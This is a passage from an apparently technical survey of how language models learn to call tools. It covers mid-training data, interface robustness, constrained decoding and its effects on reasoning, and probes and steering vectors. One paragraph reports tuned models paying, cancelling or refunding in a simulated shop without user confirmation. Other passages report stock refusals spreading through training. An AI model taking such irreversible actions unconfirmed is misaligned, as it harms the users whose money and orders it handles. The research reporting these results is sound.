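Training on documentation helped about as much on BFCL as a general mid-training mix did. Most of the gain on BFCL came from questions and records written by other models, so "mid-training" here largely means training on a very large set of worked examples. The variants differ in length as well as content, so the exact contributions are uncertain.

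Jiang and colleagues didn't try moving those records into the fine-tuning stage, so they leave open whether more fine-tuning would have worked as well. Their experiment is good evidence that a base model benefits from far more than 100,000 records of tool-use data, but weaker evidence that the data has to come in mid-training.

NVIDIA's recipe bears on that doubt because its fine-tuning was much longer. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter base model on 500 billion tokens, mostly from software projects: whole code repositories, proposed changes with their discussions, and logs. Only 10% of the tokens came from records of agents using tools. They then fine-tuned this model and a copy without the mid-training in the same way on 100 billion tokens. Mid-training raised the share of tasks solved from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software,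 and from 55.8% to 62.8% on a multilingual version. The benefit remained after fine-tuning on about five times as many tokens as the whole *MidTool* mix.

Much of the gain again came from the agent records. In an earlier run of 100 billion tokens, a mix without them raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than one point after full fine-tuning, while the full mix raised it by 3.8 points. Singhal and colleagues still keep the records to a small share of the mix, because very long training on fine-tuning data can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

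They also found that mid-training raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 72.2% to 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified. They inferred that the model could solve more tasks, rather than just solving the same ones more reliably. Three attempts are too few to establish that, since Oh and colleagues' base models were still catching up with their post-trained versions after 32 attempts.

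Like many of the instruction-following studies, *MidTool* gives no scores for the untuned base models with a good prompt. Base models using Oh and colleagues' simple harness completed 15.6% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks on one attempt, while *MidTool*'s 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 15.5% after fine-tuning without mid-training. The models and set-ups differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a prompt alone might well have produced some of that 15.5%.

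### Learning to call and forgetting to decline

Training on tool use can also remove abilities. Kovalenko and Redchych started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which they call "base" although it was already post-trained as an assistant and could call tools. They trained an adapter on about 15,000 records from public collections and about 6,000 from an invented office with a calendar, contacts, email and a task list.

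After tuning, the model's success rate on BFCL's standard multi-turn conversations rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. Across all multi-turn tests, including those with missing tools or very long contexts, it rose from 21.9% to 26.6%. On single-turn prompts, however, the tuned model gained 157 correct answers and lost 272. In half of those losses, none of the available tools could serve the request, and the original model had correctly made no call.

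The reason lies in an earlier version of the training data, which had the opposite problem. About 780 of the sampled public records contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". A model trained on this version answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without making a call, and 255 of those answers included a claim that it lacked access to the tool in its prompt. The model still succeeded on over 99% of the office tasks, so testing only on the training domain would have missed the fault.

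Kovalenko and Redchych then removed the records with stock refusals and limited the number that opened without a tool call. The model went back to calling a tool on every simple prompt. But every public record now contained a call, and no example showed a tool that only seemed relevant. When asked for an external rate of return, the tuned model called a tool that computes the internal rate. When asked for compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator. It correctly made no call on 180 of the 240 prompts that needed no tool, compared with 213 for the original model.

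Adding office tasks in which the needed tool was missing left that figure at 180. Adding 1,500 examples in which the prompt offered tools on the right topic that couldn't do the job raised it to 215. The replies in these examples were the original model's own refusals to call a tool. The tuning had evidently overwritten the model's existing ability to judge when not to call a tool, and a fairly small number of examples was enough to restore it.

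The repair also made the model more likely to act without the user's confirmation. On 547 tasks in an online shop that the model had never seen in training, the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, the tuned model 24 times, and the version with the 1,500 extra examples 64 times. Most of these results come from one training run each, but the differences are large, and they suggest that the balance of training examples strongly affects when a small model calls a tool and when it stops to ask.

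In the same study, another model's low score was partly due to the format of its calls. Phi-4-mini, a post-trained Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored zero on BFCL's hand-written calls because the official scoring program found no valid call in any of its answers. When Kovalenko and Redchych also accepted calls written as Python code or as JSON without the right tags, the model scored 24.7%. After tuning, it scored 74.5% under the official rules.

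So format alone accounts for about a third of the gain, which a more forgiving parser would have recovered without any training. Much of the rest came from learning to answer with a call at all, and to write several calls when a request needed them. On prompts that needed more than one call to the same function, accuracy rose from 12.0% under the lenient rules to 78.0%. A better prompt might have recovered some of the rest, but they didn't test one.

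### Practice on tasks the model invents

Both kinds of study rely on records from stronger models or public collections. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) did without such records by having a model invent its own exercises. They started with two copies of the same model. One, the generator, writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the other, the solver, tries to produce that call.

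A program checks that the generator's output is valid JSON, that the correct call uses a tool on the list, that it supplies every required argument, and that its values appear in the request. The generator also earns a reward for choosing the right difficulty. If the solver matches the generator's answer in $k$ of 8 attempts, its success rate is

$$\hat{p} = k/8$$

and the difficulty reward is highest when $\hat{p}$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Exercises that the solver never gets right earn nothing for difficulty, since many of them are probably faulty. After training the generator, the team has it write 10,000 exercises, keeps 2,000 and trains the solver on them from easy to hard. The whole cycle runs three times.

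Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own exercises raised its average over five tool-calling tests from 24.9% to 47.8% (the five published scores average 47.3%). The 0.5-billion-parameter version rose from 15.5% to about 31%, while the two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, gained only four to five points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's own exercises worked at least as well as four public datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, which raised its average to between 43.6% and 46.1%.

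Acikgoz and colleagues describe this as learning tool calling "from scratch" and call the starting models base models, but all of them are Instruct versions, already trained to follow instructions and possibly to call tools. The result therefore doesn't show that a true base model could teach itself to call tools.

It fits the intermediate position well, though. The solver practised only on exercises from another copy of the same model, with no outside examples, although the researchers wrote the instructions and checks. Training nearly doubled the score, so the starting model probably had much more tool-calling ability than its first attempts showed. Freezing the generator, so that it couldn't learn to write better exercises, cut the final average by 6.2 points. A suitable level of difficulty therefore mattered, but most of the gain remained without it.

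### A marker the model almost never wrote

Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, measured how unlikely a tool call is before training makes it common. The paper used a Spanish-language security model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose format requires a special token before each call. At the start of a reply that should have been a call, the model gave this token a probability of between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. Sampling would produce the token once in 10,000 to 100,000 such replies, and a well-formed call even less often.

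The model had already been through a training phase of about 6 billion tokens in which tool-use data made up 30% of the mix. Santillana tested earlier checkpoints and found one that gave the marker an average probability of 0.43. That checkpoint wrote correct calls for three of five examples, all three copied exactly from training text. Over the next 12,000 steps, while the model trained mainly on web prose, the probability fell below one in a million, and the later tool-use phase did not restore it.

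A targeted training run of 2,202 steps, about 3.3 hours on one GPU, raised the probability to between 0.996 and 0.998. The training data combined tool-use examples with general conversations and security reasoning. On 166 new requests that needed a call, the repaired model chose the right tool and gave suitable arguments 53.6% of the time, up from zero before the repair. The run therefore did more than make one token likely, although the model mostly recited the answers to requests from its training data.

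It is less clear why this run succeeded when the earlier phase, with 6 billion tokens, had failed. In follow-up runs, a narrower dataset and a lower learning rate also restored the format, so neither varied data nor a high learning rate seems essential. The earlier phase may have diluted the tool-use examples with too much other text.

The models also learnt how to call tools far more readily than when to call them. Santillana compared the repaired model with a smaller sibling that had trained mostly on code and technical text and could write calls without a dedicated tool-use training phase. When a question mentioned a shell command or a known security flaw but needed no call, the repaired model answered without one 17% of the time and the sibling did so 9% of the time.

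Santillana, working alone, calls the comparison between the siblings a natural experiment because the models differ in size, amount of training and data order. The original repaired model was lost, so the figures come from a repeat of the run. The marker measurement doesn't depend on that comparison, but it covers only one way of writing a call. A model that has forgotten the marker could still write a call in plain JSON, as Phi-4-mini did in code.

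The case also shows that a loose test can hide a model's failure to call tools. Before the repair, a scoring program that looked for tool names gave the two siblings almost the same score, 0.650 and 0.660, even though the larger one never made a call. The program gave it credit for prose that mentioned the tools.

### Tool use or one interface

If training teaches a model to decide from a tool's description whether to call it, renaming the tool should make little difference. A model that has only learnt to associate certain requests with certain tool names will fail when those names change. Several studies from 2026 test this by changing the interface but not the task.

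Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another post-trained model, on 6,050 examples of map look-ups and calculations. One copy had supervised fine-tuning and another had reinforcement learning. They then changed the interface in several ways:

- They replaced each tool's name with a synonym or a meaningless label such as "Tool_2A3D".
- They renamed the key that holds a call's arguments from "arguments" to "args" or "parameters".
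- They returned results as tables or plain logs instead of JSON.
- They kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the description to forbid its use.

Changing keys and result formats did little harm to either copy, but changing names and descriptions did much more, especially after supervised fine-tuning, and the harm grew as training went on. The supervised copy often called a forbidden tool because its name was familiar. The copy trained by reinforcement learning made fewer such errors, perhaps because wrong calls had lowered its reward during training, while the supervised examples included no penalty for ignoring a description. Both copies did badly when the new documentation reversed the order in which two tools had to run.

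The team then altered 30% of the supervised examples by rewording tool names and documentation, inserting unexpected responses, and adding failures from which the model couldn't recover. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with tests on unchanged tools. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks the model declined.

| Model | Familiar tool now forbidden | Response redirects to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Impossible tasks declined |
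|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning with altered examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more dependent on the interface, though the untuned model may have started from a lower score and so had less to lose. Training on the altered examples removed most of that dependence. These examples were generated without knowledge of the exact test changes but covered similar kinds of change, so a new kind might still cause problems. The model declined nearly all impossible tasks, but it also needs testing on possible ones to see whether it wrongly declines those too, since stock refusals spread easily in Kovalenko and Redchych's model.

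Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, argue that varying the interface isn't enough by itself. If training scores each version separately, a model can learn a different shortcut for each one. Their method replaces tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01" and makes a second version of the same prompt with the labels changed, the tools reordered and inferior copies of the tools added. It then penalises the model for choosing differently in the two versions. Leaving out some details, the loss is

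$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid x') \,\|\, \pi(a \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the prompt, $a$ is the choice of a tool or of no tool, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the researchers made both versions, they know which tool in one corresponds to which tool in the other.

Interface changes not seen in training cut a post-trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. A new method recovered 10.5%, leaving more than half of the loss. It did not lower accuracy on the original interface, and it did better than training on varied interfaces alone. The method also needs a small program that replaces the real tool names with neutral ones whenever the model is in use, so part of the fix is outside the model's weights.

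Tajdini and colleagues, like Lv and colleagues, started from post-trained models, so neither study shows how a base model would first learn an interface. Singhal and colleagues started from base models and mid-trained them on records from more than ten agent programs, each with its own instructions and tool definitions. Both models improved with every agent program they tested. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short fine-tuning run, the larger model gained an average of 8.6 points across those programs on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variety of programs from the other benefits of mid-training, but it does show that tool-use training can improve a model well beyond a single interface.

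## What makes output obey a format: prompt, training or decoder

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, train the model to produce it, or use software that enforces it as the model generates each token, which can prevent badly formed tool calls. You can't tell from a reply that parses correctly which of these methods was responsible.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports results from the company's own test of complex JSON schemas. The older gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained on complicated schemas scored 93%, and enforcing the schema during decoding raised its score to 100%. The first gain can't all be credited to schema training, because the two models differed in many other ways. The last seven points are cleaner evidence of the decoder's effect, since only the decoding changed.

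*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a collection of about 40,700 working schemas from GitHub and a public schema library, including 36,960 for training.

### Enforcement, one token at a time

Constrained decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how software picks from its predictions:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output.
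2. It tracks the state of the output, meaning where in the grammar the text so far has got to.
3. The model computes a probability for every token as usual, and the software sets the probability of each token that the grammar forbids in that state to zero.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, samples a token, updates the state and repeats the process.

If $p(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$, and $m(w)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

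$$p'(w) = \frac{m(w)\,p(w)}{\sum_v m(v)\,p(v)}$$

The set of permitted tokens changes as the output is written. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through the name of a field. Some software tracks these changes with a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and so can't match brackets nested to any depth. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves and so can describe such nesting. It prepares the grammar when a developer first submits a schema, which usually takes less than ten seconds.

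Suppose a model is partway through the call for the weather in Oslo and has just written `"units": "`. The schema permits only "celsius" and "fahrenheit". With invented probabilities, and treating each candidate as a single token, the step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `celsius` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.86 |
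| `metric` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `fahrenheit` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.14 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.35, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.35. This keeps the ratios between them the same, so "celsius" is still six times as likely as "fahrenheit". Enforcement cuts the chance of breaking the schema from 65% to zero, but it also nearly triples the chance of "fahrenheit", and the grammar contains nothing about which unit the user wants.

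### Valid output with the wrong content

Masking can turn a minor formatting fault into a wrong answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the right answer is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000". The grammar forbids the comma, which forces the model onto a less likely continuation, and it might write "890000" instead.

Suppose a weather tool accepts only cities on a list, which includes "Delhi" and "New York" but not "New Delhi", and a user asks about New Delhi. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.90 and "Delhi" 0.10, and the grammar permits both because each begins a name on the list. After "New", the model gives "Delhi" 0.99 and "York" 0.01, but the grammar permits only "York". The tool therefore gets a request for New York 90% of the time, although the model without the grammar would have written "New York" less than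 1% of the time.

The trouble is that the mask checks only whether the next token is permitted, not whether the model finds the rest of that path likely. An ideal method would compare complete outputs:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y\ \text{valid}} p(y)}$$

Here "Delhi" has a probability of 0.10 and "New York" 0.009, so the ideal method would choose "Delhi" 92% of the time. Exact sampling of this kind is intractable in general, according to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), though several methods approximate it. Putting the list of cities in the prompt is an easier remedy, because it makes the model more likely to start with "Delhi".

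Mistakes like this are also hard to undo, because a JSON call has no place for a correction, while in ordinary prose a model can correct itself in the next sentence. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025; not the Lin of URIAL) therefore recommends considering many options at each step of a call and quickly discarding all but the most promising.

### How well models follow real schemas

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six systems that enforce them. They also ran a small post-trained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with two worked examples in the prompt and no enforcement. The table shows how often this model's output matched the schema, alone and with three of the enforcement systems:

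| Schemas | No enforcement | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% |

Even a model with a billion parameters got most function-call schemas right without enforcement. The schemas that defeated it were large ones, and these also defeated much of the enforcement software. Some systems reject schemas with features they don't support, and others accept them but leave some rules unenforced. Outlines did worse than no enforcement on the GitHub schemas mainly because it often exceeded the test's time limits. OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of the largest schemas but produced valid output for all of those. The guarantee that comes with constrained decoding therefore covers only schemas that the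 software fully supports. (The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so its first place deserves some caution, and these results date from January 2025.)

Larger post-trained models now rarely need enforcement for schemas of moderate size. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. When the source was ordinary text, 18 of them matched the schema more than 95% of the time without enforcement, and GPT-5.4 matched it 99.9% of the time.

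The values in the fields were much less reliable. The best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of them right, and GPT-5.4 got 82.5%. Only 48.6% of GPT-5.4's answers were right in every field. The scoring is strict, since "United States" earns nothing where the reference answer is "American", but some of the errors are real. For example, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and one model wrote "25 to 35", which no schema check would catch.

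Singh and colleagues also turned on enforcement for three models working from meeting transcripts, the hardest material in the test:

| Model | Schema matched, not enforced | Schema matched, enforced | Values right, not enforced | Values right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

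An answer that breaks the schema gets no credit for its values, so enforcement can raise the values score simply by making more answers valid, and that seems to be all it did. Dividing the values score by the share of valid answers gives about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with or without enforcement, 24% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 21% for GPT-5.4. The fall in GPT-5.4's compliance is odd, but some answers may have hit the 2,048-token limit before the closing brace, which enforcement can't prevent.

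### Whether formats harm reasoning

Some researchers suspect that enforcing a format makes models reason worse, in addition to leaving wrong values in place. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on several tasks and concluded that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. But on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label, JSON often did as well as free text or better.

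Much of their evidence concerns prompts rather than decoders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 75.1% of GSM8K problems in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. The decoder did not enforce the format in any of these conditions. In a test of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. Every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before any reasoning.

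*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) is a reply published by .txt, the company that makes the Outlines library. It showed that one of the JSON prompts for the last-letter task told Llama to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt, with an example in the required format, and compared enforced with unenforced output. Enforced output now scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects that people swap.

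The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the claim that enforcement improves reasoning is less so. Kurt's company has a commercial interest in the result, and the four-point gain on last letters amounts to six questions out of 150. The schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gives the model a hint about the answer as well as a format.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's results for Llama and then tested GPT-4o-mini. Free text and enforced JSON scored about the same on GSM8K and last letters. On the swapped-objects task, free text scored 95.1% and enforced JSON 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with free text at 92.7% and enforced JSON at 65.9%. But JSON from ordinary function calling, without strict enforcement, scored 69.5% with the same examples. So JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's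 accuracy on this task, but most of the drop didn't come from the decoder's mask.

Lee and colleagues separated the two causes by keeping the prompt the same and turning enforcement on and off. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats:

| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
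| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered scores by about four points, and enforcing it lowered them by another one and a half. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss, so the models could still solve the problems. Putting the reasoning first in JSON doesn't always prevent the loss. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) had Llama-3.1-405B plan its solutions to 200 mathematics problems in either JSON or prose, with the reasoning before the answer in both cases. It solved 63.5% with JSON plans and 75.5% with prose plans.

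The loss of accuracy also varies between models. Lee and colleagues found none on average for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast, and suggest that post-training may be one reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) proposes that a format lowers accuracy only when a task is already near the limit of the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in either format. A smaller Haiku model scored 80.7% with a detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with a JSON prompt containing the same information, though every answer parsed. Even Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. The proposal fits these three results, but it doesn't by itself explain why Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on average in Lee and colleagues' study.

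Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions masking can't reduce accuracy. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning so far are fixed, and the right answer $y^*$ satisfies the grammar. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer, then

$$p'(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge p(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ can be greater than one. In the New Delhi example, the chance of "Delhi" was 10% before masking and is still 10% afterwards, just as the theorem requires. Masking only turned "New Delhi", which already counted as wrong, into "New York". For someone using the tool, though, that is a worse mistake. The software can catch an unknown city and ask again, but it will report the weather in New York without complaint.

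The experiments agree with the theorem. With the same prompt and format, enforcement did at least as well as free decoding, and most of the benefit came from narrowing the possible answers, for example to exactly four letters. But the proof covers only the final answer. If the grammar also restricts the reasoning, enforcement can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

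Enforcing a format with a grammar can sharply reduce accuracy. *The Format Tax* reports that GPT-5.4-nano solved 88.9% of a set of mathematics problems in free text, about 86% when asked for XML, and 29.5% when a grammar enforced the XML. Under the grammar, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had trained the newer model to work under JSON grammars, and that this training didn't carry over to XML. If so, a model may need training to write sensible content under a particular kind of enforcement, even though the enforcement alone guarantees the syntax.

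### A base model under a grammar

Constrained decoding works with any model that gives probabilities for the next token. With a grammar for the weather call, a base model or even a network with random weights will always write valid JSON, provided the software supports the schema and the output finishes. Valid format is therefore evidence of pretraining or post-training only if the model was free to get the format wrong.

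Kurt says that constrained decoding works perfectly well with models that only continue text, but he tested an instruction-tuned model. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing a grammar on its own. When a grammar enforced a format that the prompt never mentioned, the output was incoherent, so they left that condition out. Their models were all post-trained, so a base model is unlikely to do better without a description of the format.

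However, a grammar can supply much of a tool call. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOOLSPEC* that the schema determines most of a call's tokens, including the braces, quotation marks and field names. If the grammar also requires a call and there is only one tool, the model in the Oslo example chooses only the place and the unit. Those choices can show what a model has learnt, so comparing a base model with its tuned version is fairer when the same grammar is enforced on both.

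Invalid format is also weak evidence, because constraining the output with a grammar might have recovered, without further training, some of the points that Phi-4-mini lost by writing its calls in the wrong notation.

The unenforced scores are more informative, but they all come from post-trained models. The two examples in the prompt could explain much of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 90% on function-call schemas, but so could post-training, since Meta had tuned the related Llama 3.1 models to follow JSON schemas. Testing the base version with the same two examples and no grammar would help show which mattered more.

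## What training changes inside the model

Post-training can change a model's behavior by building new mechanisms in the network or by changing how the network uses mechanisms it learned in pretraining. Researchers can't tell which happened from outputs alone, so they also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, so most studies examine that position.

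### Reading, pushing and swapping

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "needs a tool", from a hidden state $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about the label, though the model may not use it. The label may also be predictable from the words of the prompt, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a classifier that uses only the text.

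A steering vector tests influence instead. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in an added instruction $x^+$, such as a request for JSON, and averaged the difference between their hidden states:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i)\big)$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states for new prompts that didn't mention the format led four post-trained models to meet the format requirement about 30% of the time, up from about 10% by accident. With written instructions, they met it 60% to 90% of the time, so the vector reproduced only part of what an instruction does. A vector can also work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, such as making an opening brace more likely whatever the request.

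Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version by applying one model's probe or vector to the other, or by swapping hidden states or whole layers between them. Stolfo and colleagues found that vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also made the base models follow instructions better, sometimes more than the base models' own vectors did. The base models could evidently use the signal in these vectors, and tuning may have helped mainly by making that signal clearer.

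### Whether a task needs a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied six post-trained Qwen3 and Llama models. Some tasks were easy without a tool, such as adding 20 + 20 or naming the capital of France. Others ranged up to nearly impossible without one, such as arithmetic with trillions or questions about invented places. Each model first tried every task without tools, and the researchers labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool.

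A probe trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' actual tool calls were much less selective. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Based on the probe's output, software began each reply with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 0.48 per task, or 38%, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Prompting the models to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because it also discouraged calls that the models needed.

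For three of the models, Sun and colleagues compared the probe with fine-tuning on the same 900 tasks. The fine-tuning data contained direct answers for tasks the model had solved alone and complete tool-use records for tasks it had failed.

| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 88.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Calls | 2,709 | 2,211 | 2,128 |
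| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 89.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Calls | 2,118 | 2,140 | 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 79.5% | 81.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calls | 3,708 | 3,777 | 2,381 |

The probe cut tool calls by 21% to 38%, while fine-tuning cut them only for the smallest model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples didn't help. But fine-tuning made every model more accurate, and the probe lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by almost ten points. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that a better training objective would teach models when to call a tool. The objective tested here didn't directly penalise needless calls.

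The average also includes Llama-3.3-70B, on which the probe had little effect. The model's accuracy rose from 83.1% to about 88% with the inserted sentence, but its accuracy and number of calls barely changed when the team moved the threshold for recommending a tool, so its behavior depended little on what the sentence recommended.

"Already know" overstates the probe result. Arithmetic with trillions looks hard, so a classifier that saw only the text might also do well. The probe worked within each difficulty level, so it detected more than the level, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be independent of surface cues. On six ordinary question-answering datasets, the probe scored 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining, so only part of the signal carried over.

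*ASA* (2026) reports an even better probe. In small Qwen2.5 models, it almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't. Those models were also post-trained, so neither result can show whether the signal came from pretraining.

### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested base models in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the hidden states for two or three example requests per tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. In the Gemma and Llama base models, this method found the right tool even though the models wrote calls poorly. Gemma still wrote them poorly when given the start of the JSON, so its difficulty wasn't only in starting a call. The base version of Qwen3 4B already wrote calls well.

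Averages from the base version of Gemma 3 4B also worked in the tuned version, and vice versa. In the middle layers, the method kept 78% to 93% of its accuracy after the swap, which suggests that tuning left much of this information in the same form.

A separate sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, did about as well from the request alone, so these results are not good evidence that base models select tools internally before they can call them. A base model's hidden state may show only that a request is about the weather, not that the model has matched it to a weather tool.

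Wu and colleagues tried to separate a signal for the model's own choice of tool from a signal for the request by shuffling the list of tools, which can change the choice without changing the request. Only the tuned Gemma 3 4B gave clear evidence of a signal for its own choice. When shuffling changed its choice, its hidden state matched the tool it chose under the same order 172 times and the tool it chose under the other order 75 times. The two counts were equal for Qwen3 4B and too close to pass the team's test for Llama 3.1 8B.

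Steering gives better evidence that tuned models use such signals. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations made eight tuned models name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. In the last layer, this worked no better than directly raising the score of the tool name's first token. In the middle layers of the three models examined closely, it changed more calls than raising the score did, so steering there influenced something earlier than the choice of a word.

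### A vector that turns calls on and off

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which a model decides whether to call a tool. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B coding requests and a tool for writing files. The reply opened with the special marker for a tool call if the request began with "Write" or "Save", and with ordinary text if it began with "Discuss" or "Explore". They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing that one verb changed the outcome.

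They copied hidden states from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one layer and one token at a time, to find which state determines whether the model calls a tool. Copying the state at the last token in layer 24 produced a call for every test prompt. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two runs' hidden states at that point, over 300 pairs of prompts. On the other 200 pairs, adding the vector raised the tool-call rate on "discuss" prompts from zero to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "write" prompts from 100% to zero.

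Since the team had selected pairs that flipped, success on similar pairs was likely. They also tried the vector in long customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, and on requests that implied a task without an action verb. They repeated the whole procedure for six other post-trained models, each with its own vector:

| Model | Calls removed, τ²-Bench | Calls induced, τ²-Bench | Calls removed, no action verb |
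|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

Induced calls are better evidence than removed calls, because a random vector of the same length never induced a call in τ²-Bench, but random vectors sometimes removed calls. At one and a half times the normal strength, a random vector removed 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls on requests without an action verb. Any large disturbance may stop a model from making a call, but inducing one requires a vector in the right direction.

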